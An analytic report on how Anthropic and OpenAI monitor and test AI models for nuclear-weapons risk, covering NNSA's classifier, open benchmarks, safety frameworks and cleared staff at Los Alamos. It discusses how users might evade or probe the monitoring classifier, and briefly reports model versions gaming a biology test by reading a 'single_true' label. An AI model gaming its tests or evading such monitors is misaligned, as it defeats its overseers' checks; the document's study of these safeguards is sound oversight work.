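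The rate of false flags on everyday traffic is almost certainly well below 3.7%. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, whereas most people ask Claude about other things, such as code or e-mails, which a sensible version of the program would not flag. If one conversation in a hundred touches on anything nuclear, and the program wrongly flags 3.7% of the harmless ones among these and no other harmless conversations, it would produce about 370 false flags per million conversations, and about a fifth of all flags would be real. The program's performance in practice therefore depends mostly on how it treats harmless nuclear conversations, which made up only about a quarter of the test.

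### The program in use

In August 2025 Anthropic called the conversation classifier an "experimental addition" to its safeguards and said that it monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic, but did not give the percentage. If it were 10%, a single harmful conversation would have about a 9.5% chance of being flagged. Twenty such conversations would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one flag, provided that each had an independent chance. That assumption is generous, since a person whose phrasing escapes the classifier once will probably escape it again. Still, partial monitoring works better against a long project, such as building a weapon, than against a single question.

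Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the program wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic did not disclose how many. It found that a further step it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes several flagged conversations together, corrected the mistake. The added context made it clear that people were discussing current events.

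The same technique may help catch a would-be weapon maker who takes a route that NNSA never listed or could not release. Anthropic also uses the technique to monitor models that operate a computer, and has found that a summarizing model can flag kinds of harm that its instructions do not explicitly cover. In one case, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

Summarization can remove false alarms from the conversation classifier's flags, but it cannot recover harmful conversations that the classifier missed. It would also have to be very accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, removing 99 of every 100 false flags and keeping every real one would raise the share of real flags from 0.26% to only about 20%. Context can also mislead, because a person can surround a technical question with talk about the news.

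Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier detects harmful conversations in use came from its own red-teamers. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that they were sending Claude as part of their routine work. They did not know it was running, so they could not have written prompts to suit it, which makes this a fairer test than the synthetic one. But they also had no reason to evade it. Anthropic did not report how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, and it described no case involving an outside user.

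People make some of the final decisions. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) is a July job advertisement for someone to read real conversations with the company's models and decide quickly whether each is "benign research or a credible attempt at harm". Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted the post among 32 openings at the company for people to prevent misuse. Anthropic asked for a degree in physics or a nuclear field, or relevant experience, and for a background in policing online content, but did not list a clearance among the qualifications. The person who settles the hardest cases may therefore know no more about NNSA's reasoning than the engineers do.

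A filter's test score also doesn't show which conversations pass through it, and its accuracy is irrelevant to those that don't. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. There is no public sign of a similar gap in the nuclear monitoring.

### Whether Claude has anything to give away

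Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as security theater. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the conversation classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

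If NNSA's specialists failed to get weapons secrets out of Claude during red-teaming, the simplest explanation would be that nobody had trained it on any. The failure would then be weak evidence of how well Claude's safeguards work, or of what a later model might be able to deduce.

The argument is weaker against the conversation classifier, which can be useful even if Claude knows no secrets. Someone who spends a week asking how to make weapons material has shown intent, even if every answer was wrong, and the company has good reason to notice. Some users, such as state programs, may also bring their own secrets, in which case Claude's training data would matter much less.

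Khlaaf's argument also assumes that a weapon maker is held back by a lack of secret information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) considers it possible that a non-state group could build a crude device from public information. A model could help such a group by finding, sorting and explaining that information.

But this reply to Khlaaf creates a difficulty for Anthropic. If public sources are enough, a determined person who loses access to Claude can still consult them. Case Lackner and Kara note that specialists generally see access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck, and guards and fences protect most of that material. The value of the safeguard then depends on how much time and expertise a model saves someone who works from public sources. Anthropic's account of the conversation classifier contains no measurement of this, though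 NNSA may have a secret one.

The emphasis on material also raises the question of whether the indicators cover the right conversations. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic planned to share its work, has concentrated on theft and sabotage at civilian nuclear sites. Its *Research Update* (2026), which followed workshops with nuclear security experts, identifies the main concern as a model combining scattered public information to find weaknesses in a facility. A thief preparing such an attack would ask about doors, guards and transport schedules, and might never mention weapons physics. NNSA designed its indicators to detect weapons development, so they may miss such questions. Extending them would be hard because, as the Forum points out, much of the harmful knowledge would also apply to other critical infrastructure.

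### What outsiders cannot check

People outside Anthropic and NNSA can't settle most of these questions, because they have not seen the indicators, the prompts or the errors. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list would show a weapon maker which subjects to avoid or disguise. If Claude refused to answer whenever the conversation classifier flagged a question, a user could also work out some of the indicators by trying hundreds of variations. Silent monitoring reveals less, although a user whose account Anthropic closes still learns something from the closure.

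Other details would not reveal any topic. Anthropic could publish the number of benign prompts in its test, whether the final prompts were new to the program, how much traffic it monitors, how many flags it gets in a month and what share of them reviewers confirm. Its August 2025 account includes none of these. The monthly flags and the share confirmed would let readers replace the invented false-alarm rates above with a rough estimate of the real burden. Publishing those two figures would somewhat embarrass the company if the share were low, but I don't see how it would help a weapon maker.

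An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in July 2026 that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before releasing a model. That statement is relevant to whether competent people have examined the problem, but it does not let anyone else check their findings.

Outside experts have asked for better ways to share such information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February roundtable where several speakers complained that policymakers and AI developers do not understand each other's fields well enough. One of its policy options is to set up regular channels among government, AI companies, national laboratories and outside experts. The participants were mainly concerned with AI in nuclear forces, but NNSA's list is a working example of such a channel, except that outside experts have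 no part in it.

### Whether other companies adopted it

Anthropic presented the project as a model for other companies. It could reach Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. But the tool is harder to share than the approach because it incorporates NNSA's indicators. If the list of indicators is controlled unclassified information, only approved recipients may have it. Anthropic wrote that other developers could build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests that each company would have to approach the agency separately.

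The Frontier Model Forum has not named any company that adopted the list. The only news item on its page about this work, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, is the Axios story on Anthropic's announcement. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions keyword-flagging programs as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's account, but reports no adoption. This is weak evidence that nobody adopted the list, because the Forum publishes material on nuclear threats only after specialists have reviewed it, and member companies could be using the indicators without announcing it.

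NNSA might also struggle to repeat the exercise for several companies. The agency leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, a Department of Energy page on its national security work. But *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, the Technology Modernization Fund's description of NNSA's request for federal money, says that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". NNSA had an incentive to stress its needs in that request, but its work with Anthropic was also slow, with a year of red-teaming before the two began on safeguards.

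Even if every large American company used the list, it would not cover models that anyone can download. A conversation classifier runs on the company's computers alongside the model, so a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave the classifier out. Case Lackner and Kara argue that the spread of such models means the people who protect nuclear sites must take the lead.

Anthropic still had some form of nuclear monitoring in July 2026, since the new analyst was to take over and improve its workflows and help engineers with the detection models. The Anthropic advertisement does not mention NNSA's list, so it is unclear whether the 2025 program was still running by late 2026, or whether NNSA had revised the indicators for newer models. The Frontier Model Forum, meanwhile, had turned to facilities and materials, and explained in its January update that this focus avoided the need for highly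 classified information. It also proposed future tests of AI models that would use no sensitive or classified material.

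## OpenAI's nuclear tests without classified information

OpenAI has tested its models for nuclear risk with multiple-choice questions based on unclassified knowledge. It ran the tests on its own computers and published the scores. It was already using this method in December 2024, when it released the system card for its o1 model. OpenAI (2025) described the method again in the February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, ten months after NNSA began testing Claude in a classified environment. The card says that OpenAI "did not use or access any U.S. classified information or restricted data". OpenAI wrote that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

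### The two question sets

Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and fellow at MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Security and Policy, wrote both sets of questions. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering and emphasizes subjects that matter for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The second has 87 harder questions that require calculation, connections between fields, and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that specialists rarely write down).

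OpenAI describes the harder set as covering nine topics, though its list seems to contain ten. Only two of them, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a nuclear explosive. Most of the others concern sabotage or radioactive sources, which someone could use to contaminate an area without a nuclear explosion. A model's total score on this set is therefore a fairly poor measure of its ability to answer questions about nuclear weapons in particular.

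Deep research, OpenAI's tool for long web searches, scored highest on both sets, with 77% on the first and 74% on the second. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the smaller o3-mini on the first set. On the second, it showed a "9% uplift" over the older GPT-4o, which probably means nine percentage points.

These scores are less precise than they look. If the 87 questions are a random sample of the hard questions Hecla might have asked, the standard error of a 74% score is

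√(0.74 × 0.26 / 87) ≈ 0.047

and the 95% range runs from about 65% to 83%. For 77% on 222 questions, the range is about 71% to 83%. OpenAI calculates its own ranges by resampling the model's attempts at each question, and it acknowledges that this can understate the uncertainty when a set is small.

OpenAI called GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o significant. Nine points on this set is about eight questions. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time if GPT-4.5 got eight questions right that GPT-4o had missed and missed none that GPT-4o had got right, but about 12% of the time if it gained 14 and lost six. OpenAI did not publish which case was closer to its results.

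Guessing also inflates the scores. OpenAI does not say how many options each question has, but if there were four, a model that could answer 65% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score about 74%.

More importantly, a multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognize a right answer, while a weapon maker would need it to produce one. OpenAI accounted for this in one of the biology tests in the same card, where it rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions because that made them "harder and more realistic". It also had 19 scientists with doctorates take that test for comparison. OpenAI mentions no human score for either nuclear set, so readers cannot tell whether 74% is the level of a student or of a professor.

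### From the scores to a verdict

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not "meaningfully assist" in developing radiological or nuclear weapons, as far as the company could judge from unclassified information. The scores alone don't support this conclusion, because OpenAI set no threshold for a worrying result and a score in the seventies suggests the model knew much of the material.

Most of the support comes from a separate argument that a well-informed person still cannot build a bomb without fissile material or the equipment to produce it. This argument is good for nuclear weapons but much weaker for radiological ones, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day. OpenAI's own list of topics includes the illicit acquisition of both kinds.

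The physical argument also doesn't depend on the model. It would have been just as strong if GPT-4.5 had scored 30% or 100%, so it is unclear what result could have changed OpenAI's mind.

OpenAI described its safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. It removed a narrow set of material with little or no legitimate use from the training data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitored use. Staff could do all this without a clearance, but they had to rely on public knowledge of which details matter when deciding what to remove or refuse. Anthropic had NNSA's list of risk indicators to guide such decisions.

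### A risk that OpenAI stopped rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which dangerous abilities to measure and what to do about them. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological threats in one tracked category, rated from low to critical. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium in this category because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The GPT-4.5 system card gives no separate rating for nuclear risk.

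The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect that April and has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to a lower tier of "research categories". To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with tools available in about 2021), and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy.

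OpenAI does not specify which of these tests nuclear risk failed, but its explanation suggests it was mainly measurability. OpenAI acknowledges that basic information on weapons design is public, but argues that the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified. It concludes that weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also cites the physical obstacles, which might count against the risk being net new. The failed test can't have been severity, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

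The move changed OpenAI's commitments on nuclear risk. For a tracked category, OpenAI tests every major release, publishes the evaluations, and must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. Nuclear risk, now a research category, has no such threshold. OpenAI instead commits to developing its account of the threat, working on better measurements, and sharing summaries "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the findings periodically.

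Under the framework, OpenAI would worry about a model that could meaningfully enable someone to create a radiological threat, or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear one "while remaining undetected". Read literally, that condition may exclude help to a country whose weapons program is already known, whereas Anthropic's description of the nuclear threat includes state programs with moderate resources. OpenAI plans to respond by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

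This arrangement is somewhat circular. OpenAI doesn't track nuclear risk partly because it can't measure it without classified information, and because it doesn't track the risk, its framework doesn't require it to obtain that measurement before a release. In OpenAI's defense, a threshold that nobody can test would give only an appearance of control. OpenAI also explained its reasons publicly, which Anthropic did not do when it dropped nuclear risk from its own thresholds ten months later.

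OpenAI has handled uncertainty about biology differently. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model's reasoning version could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated that version as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. If it had applied the same rule to nuclear risk, its inability to rule out a dangerous model would have been a reason for more protection. OpenAI could reply that its biology tests had shown models close to the threshold, and that a biological weapon does not require a uranium enrichment plant. That distinction is reasonable, but it again relies on the physical obstacles and not on any test of the model.

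### From o3 to GPT-6

OpenAI released the first models under the new framework, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. It reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both below High in all three tracked categories. Later system cards use the same three categories. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the new models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

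OpenAI does address nuclear risk in a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union. The policy lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a single category and covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But the category's two upper risk tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, so a model that was extremely good at nuclear weapons work would not fit either one.

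The passage on nuclear weapons repeats much of the 2025 text, including the claim about a classified context. In 2025 OpenAI promised to engage with "US national security stakeholders" on how to assess the risk, and a year later it repeated the promise but omitted "US".

By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to cybersecurity, where OpenAI's Astra model was nearing the "Critical" threshold. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it still assessed the model under the existing three categories. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The card's capabilities assessment has no nuclear section.

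The same card describes extensive work on biology, a category that OpenAI does track. The company ran four tests for the High threshold and four for Critical, and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set some of the thresholds. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. An independent group, SecureBio, tested a version of the model without the usual refusals. OpenAI has published no comparable work on nuclear risk. It could have done most of this with nuclear specialists from universities, without access to classified information.

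Other tests may now cover some of the old nuclear questions. Sabotage of nuclear power plants was a topic in Hecla's harder set, and the cybersecurity scenarios for Astra include attacks on industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure. Astra may also still refuse questions about building a bomb, even though it has no nuclear rating. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it trains its models not to assist with high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests whether they refuse.

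Refusals make an open test harder to interpret. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge in biology, and it scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right, a gap of 16 questions. For its tracked categories, OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. But the nuclear scores it quoted for GPT-4.5 and deep research came from versions with safety training, so they may understate the models' knowledge.

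### A false "safe"

An open test can miss a dangerous model because it leaves out the steps that matter most. Suppose that building a weapon requires solving ten problems, and that public sources explain eight of them well. An open test can cover only those eight, so a model that could help with the other two would get the same score as one that could not.

Testers could try to infer from a model's performance on the open steps whether it could help with the missing ones. In an invented example, one model in 20 could help with the decisive steps. Of those models, 95% would do well on the open test, but so would 80% of harmless models, because strong models can generally do textbook physics. A good score would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to about 5.9%, and a bad score would lower it to about 1.3%.

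With these numbers, the test is useful mainly when a model does badly. OpenAI similarly says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. This is a serious limitation in 2026, because a strong model will pass a test of textbook knowledge whether or not it is dangerous.

Even a low score is reassuring only if a model needs the textbook knowledge to help with the rest of a weapons project. That seems likely for weapons physics, but it is less clear for the ordinary engineering, programming and purchasing that any large project involves, where a capable agent might be useful without knowing much about nuclear weapons. Hecla's sets consist of separate questions, so they do not test whether a model can carry out a long task.

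The answer key is also a weak point, because someone without access to classified information has to mark answers against the public literature, which may be wrong on sensitive points. Cleared specialists may not be allowed to correct it. A model that worked out the true answer would then be marked wrong, making the test least reliable on the most dangerous questions.

Hiring outside experts does not remove this problem, because a contractor, like an AI company, needs government sponsorship to use classified material. Amazon used a contractor, Nemesys Insights, for radiological and nuclear testing of its Nova models. A specialist firm may know the subject better than an AI company does and has less reason to want the model to pass, though the AI company still pays it.

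### A false alarm

A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat public knowledge as dangerous. A graduate student in nuclear engineering would normally score well on the 222 general questions. But a model that discusses enrichment fluently may look like a threat to someone from another field, even if everything it says is in library books. The company might then make the model refuse whole subjects without making anyone safer.

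OpenAI's "net new" criterion is meant to prevent this, since it concerns what a model adds to the tools people already had. Multiple-choice scores can't measure that. A better test would be to give the same tasks to two groups, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. Organizers could do this with unclassified tasks, although they would again have to leave out the decisive ones.

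OpenAI warns in the o3 card that a model able to browse the web may look up an answer instead of working it out, which inflates its score. Deep research was built to browse, and it scored highest on both nuclear sets. If it found the answers online, its scores are poor evidence of reasoning ability. They would still be relevant to a weapon maker, who can use an answer whether the model looked it up or worked it out. But the answers would already have been public, and the model would only have saved the user some searching.

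### The case for open tests

Despite these faults, outsiders know far more about OpenAI's nuclear tests than about NNSA's. OpenAI published the number of questions, their subjects, who wrote them and some of the scores. Readers can calculate the margin of error, see that few of the topics concern nuclear explosives, and argue that OpenAI's conclusion doesn't follow from the results. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can criticize NNSA's tests of Claude in the same detail. Those tests may be much better, or they may have flaws that no one has noticed.

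Such flaws are common, even in tests written by capable people. When OpenAI reviewed a protein-binding test for Astra, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked out how many right answers to look for from a label in the test's software that included the phrase "single_true". In a public cybersecurity test, OpenAI found that the grading program could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw, so it built a better method and reported this to the test's maintainers. If the tests had been classified, far fewer people could have looked at the transcripts, and an outside user could not have reported a fault.

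Open tests are also quick and cheap to repeat. OpenAI ran automated evaluations throughout GPT-4.5's training and again on the finished model, and could compare the results with those of earlier models. Open tests need no government sponsor or approved computer. A company's foreign employees, who cannot receive Restricted Data, can work on them, and so can companies in other countries.

Later models may train on published questions and learn the answers. OpenAI kept its biology questions on tacit knowledge unpublished for this reason. For a nuclear test, it could publish some questions as examples, keep the rest private, and let outside specialists inspect the whole set under a confidentiality agreement.

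OpenAI could also combine open and classified tests. It already divides its evaluations into automated ones, which it runs on every major model, and "deep dives" by experts, which check what the automated ones suggest. For nuclear risk, an open test would screen each new model, and people with clearances would examine only those that did well. By 2026 nearly every leading model might do well, so the open questions would have to become harder to be useful as a screen. For the classified tests, OpenAI would need NNSA, or its own cleared staff working at a weapons laboratory.

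## OpenAI staff with clearances at Los Alamos

Before OpenAI published the GPT-4.5 card, it had arranged for some of its staff to advise a weapons laboratory. On 30 January 2025, it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists mostly civilian uses, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. For the laboratories' nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations on AI safety by its researchers with security clearances.

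NNSA had its own specialists test Claude and sent Anthropic general findings. OpenAI's arrangement lets an OpenAI employee with a clearance see some of the classified work, so someone who knows the model well can also learn how it behaves on weapons problems. The benefit to OpenAI depends on what that employee may tell others at the company.

### What the laboratory uses the model for

Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model (the numbers that make up the trained model) to the laboratory in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. Scientists at first used o3 on Venado for general research. In August, by Keating's account, the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so that they could use it for weapons research. The laboratory's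 28 August announcement of the launch (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) dated the move only to "earlier this year" and listed studies of how plutonium ages among the new uses.

OpenAI had described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing weapons and materials, but staff at Los Alamos had broader plans. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Keating that AI tools could help find a less reactive high explosive and make weapon components cheaper and easier to manufacture. OpenAI presumably uses the review of use cases to decide which of these projects to support, but its announcement does not specify who carries out the review, whether the company can refuse a use, or whether anyone later checks that scientists kept to their proposals. Neither the laboratory's August announcement nor the January one introducing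 the partnership (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) mentions the review or the cleared researchers.

Demand is too high for anyone to review every question. Gary Grider, Los Alamos National Laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start, and according to a 2026 headline on the laboratory's news page, use of the models on Venado has increased. OpenAI probably approves kinds of work, such as research on aging plutonium, and leaves the individual questions to the laboratory.

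### What a cleared researcher can do there

OpenAI has not specified which clearance its staff hold. If one of its researchers has a Q clearance and the laboratory agrees that the work requires access to a particular project, the researcher can sit beside a physicist, read the question and o3's answer, and work out whether the model misunderstood, refused or made something up. They can then reword the question and try again. NNSA's tests of Claude may have lacked this kind of help.

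The researcher can also warn against uses that seem sensible to a physicist. For example, a physicist might ask o3 to check its own calculation and treat a matching answer as independent confirmation, although a model can easily make the same mistake twice.

This is advice on how the laboratory can use the model safely, which is the most natural meaning of "consultations on AI safety". Testing whether the public version of ChatGPT could help someone build a weapon is separate work. OpenAI expected the partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but none of its later cards discussed above, starting with GPT-4.5's a month afterward, reports a classified nuclear test. OpenAI may have done such work without announcing it.

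Back at the company, the researcher can discuss matters that were never classified, such as a chat window that freezes when too many people use it. The classified prompts, o3's answers and the physicist's opinion of them must stay at the laboratory until a reviewer approves their release. Even a hint can disclose classified information, as when uncleared colleagues suggest four possible reasons for a failure and the researcher looks interested in only one.

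Such hints are easier to interpret when few employees hold clearances. If one of only two cleared researchers returns from New Mexico and immediately asks the team to work on a particular weakness, colleagues can guess where the idea came from.

### What OpenAI can't observe

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it can monitor conversations, close accounts and change the model. Venado's classified network is closed and sends nothing to OpenAI automatically, so the company can't count the questions users ask o3 there or detect attempts to get around its refusals. If the laboratory trained its copy of o3 further on its own data, OpenAI would know only if someone told it.

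Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has disclosed how much of o3's safety training remains in the version on Venado. A model that refused most questions about nuclear weapons would be of little use to weapons scientists, so the laboratory may have a more permissive version than the public does. If so, the public version might not give a worrying answer that the Venado version gives.

Cleared visitors see only a sample of what happens. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that scientists held 250,000 conversations with o3 in a year and a visitor read 1,000 of them at random. The visitor would have about a 63% chance of seeing a problem that occurred once in 1,000 conversations, and about a 10% chance of seeing one that occurred once in 10,000. A real visitor would probably see a less random sample, since the hosts choose what to show.

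### The Department of War agreement

A year later, OpenAI made a second agreement that relies on cleared employees, this time with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, promises cleared engineers who will help the government use the models, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI names three prohibited uses, none of which concerns nuclear weapons information: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

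The main difference from Los Alamos is that the department can use the model only through a cloud, where OpenAI runs the safeguards and updates its conversation classifiers. The company argues that this lets it verify for itself that the department respects the limits.

| | Los Alamos | Department of War |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The laboratory's supercomputer | A cloud |
| Who runs the safeguards | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
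| Role of cleared staff | Consult on AI safety | Help the government use the models and improve the safeguards |
| How OpenAI learns of a problem | Probably from the laboratory or a cleared visitor | Probably from its conversation classifiers and cleared staff |
| How a repair gets in | Probably by another delivery of files | OpenAI makes the change in the cloud |

The cloud agreement gives OpenAI much better ways to notice misuse. But when a classifier flags a conversation that contains classified information, only someone with the right clearance and a need to know can read it. The safety team, which lacks clearances, still depends on a cleared colleague for a summary it is allowed to read.

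OpenAI does not explain what "in the loop" means. It could mean that a researcher approves new uses in advance, reads a sample of conversations afterwards, or waits for an engineer to call. The company also does not say how many of its staff have clearances. It says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. But an employee who discovered a violation could describe it only to managers with clearances and a need to know, so the decision to terminate might rest with very few people.

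In the same document, OpenAI says it had held back from a contract for classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Yet o3 had been running on Venado's classified network since August 2025. OpenAI may have meant only military contracts, which would fit the context. Otherwise, it is unclear why OpenAI accepted the earlier deployment on Venado, where it has less control.

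Outsiders have trouble checking even the written terms of such agreements. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One version of an OpenAI contract with the Pentagon called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". On 6 February 2026, both sides signed a separate document that indicated agreement to that version. OpenAI and the Pentagon both call that version a draft and deny having agreed to the clause. OpenAI adds that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer had at first confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the clause was final, but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

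None of the released papers is marked as a draft, and the lawsuit had asked only for final documents. But OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon has made the same denial. The dispute matters for the cleared researchers because they have to do more of the safety work if a model rarely refuses requests.

### One failure on its way to the repair team

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a cleared OpenAI researcher can pass on. A physicist at Los Alamos gives o3 a long table of measurements from an old nuclear test and asks why a simulation disagrees with them. The table has gaps where an instrument failed, but o3 treats them as zeros and gives a fluent but wrong explanation. The OpenAI researcher repeats the task ten times, and o3 makes the same mistake six times.

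The researcher now knows the question, the data, the wrong step and the physicist's reasons for rejecting it, which is nearly everything an engineer would want to know. The researcher has to start the write-up on a classified computer at the laboratory, as a working paper marked Secret/Restricted Data.

A derivative classifier then compares the draft with the classification guides and removes the measurements, the name of the test and the quantity that the instrument recorded. The classifier probably also removes the disagreement with the simulation, because it could reveal a gap in the laboratory's understanding of a weapon, and might remove the length of the table, which shows how much data the test produced. This leaves a sentence such as "The model sometimes reads missing entries in long tables as zeros", perhaps with the failure rate. An ordinary software fault is unlikely to need a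 ruling from the Office of Classification, which would add to the delay.

The uncleared team in California can now try to reproduce the fault with tables of public weather data. Suppose the fault could depend on five features (the table's length, its format, the units, the share of missing entries and the wording of the question), each with four plausible settings. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the reviewer releases the settings of two features, 64 remain. OpenAI has enough computers to test all 1,024 easily, so keeping these features secret would delay the repair but probably not prevent it.

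The repair could fail if the real cause isn't among the five. For example, the laboratory might mark missing readings with an old abbreviation that the model misreads as a number. The researcher would have seen the abbreviation but couldn't mention it unless a reviewer agreed, and colleagues who had never seen the laboratory's records would be unlikely to guess it.

When the team thinks it has fixed the fault, someone has to bring the new weights to Los Alamos so the researcher can repeat the original task. If the model still failed 60% of the time, the chance of five correct answers in a row would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so five correct answers are enough to show that the repair has had some effect. If the fault had occurred in only 5% of attempts, the researcher would need about 90 correct answers in a row for the same confidence.

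| Stage | What the reader has | What the reader has lost |
|---|---|---|
| At the physicist's desk | The question, data, answer and explanation | Nothing |
| Classified draft | A written account of the fault | Most of the conversation with the physicist |
| After review | A general description, perhaps with a failure rate | The data, the subject and some of the conditions |
| Repair team | An imitation of the fault, made with public data | Certainty that it is the same fault |
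| Second test at the laboratory | "Repaired" or "not repaired" | The reason, if the repair failed |

The second test may be the most useful thing a cleared employee provides, because it uses the real data but its result reveals almost nothing secret.

Details of this fault were fairly easy to release because it had little to do with nuclear weapons. If o3 had instead correctly deduced a secret detail, the subject itself would have been sensitive, and a reviewer might have released only a warning about a broad area. Anthropic gets roughly that from NNSA without having anyone at the laboratory. So cleared staff are likely to help OpenAI more with ordinary faults than with the nuclear risks of its public models.

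If OpenAI puts the repair into the public version, everyone gets a model that is slightly better at a task that came from weapons research. That hardly matters in this example, since accountants also need tables read correctly. But if the laboratory asked for a repair to the model's understanding of some step in weapons work, OpenAI would have good reason to keep it out of the public version.

Los Alamos and OpenAI have also worked together on biology without these losses. In a study that involved using *E. coli* to produce and purify insulin, OpenAI supplied models and knowledge of how they work, and the laboratory supplied technical expertise and designed the experiments, according to Los Alamos. The published findings show ways AI can help novices carry out complex biological experiments. An OpenAI engineer of any nationality could read the findings and ask the biologists what went wrong.

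### Who can do the job

Only American citizens can have access to Restricted Data, but AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world. The person who best understands why o3 misreads a classified table may be a Canadian or Indian citizen who isn't allowed to see it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats easier immigration for AI scientists as part of making a country competitive. It also lists insider threats and the balance between security and productivity among the hard problems of protecting AI information. A company that wants to hire the best researchers and work with weapons laboratories faces both concerns.

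Suppose 20 people at a company know a model's reasoning training well. If 12 are U.S. citizens, four of those are willing to undergo an investigation, and one fails or withdraws, three are left. Each of the three must also have a need to know for the particular project. Their time at Los Alamos also takes them away from their regular jobs, where they can't use any classified findings.

The rules don't allow OpenAI to solve this by clearing many people in advance. The company has not published how many of its researchers hold clearances or how long they waited for them.

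Waiting times for clearances may be falling. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants for federal clearances. An agency official described trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a person. "Trying" suggests that the work is unfinished. A faster background check also doesn't shorten the search for a government sponsor or the time the Department of Energy takes to make its own decision.

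Even a moderate delay in getting a clearance can matter. The launch on the classified network came seven months after OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos, so an employee who applied for a clearance on the day of the agreement and waited eight months would have missed it. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so it could easily release two more models while an expert on the current one waits for a clearance.

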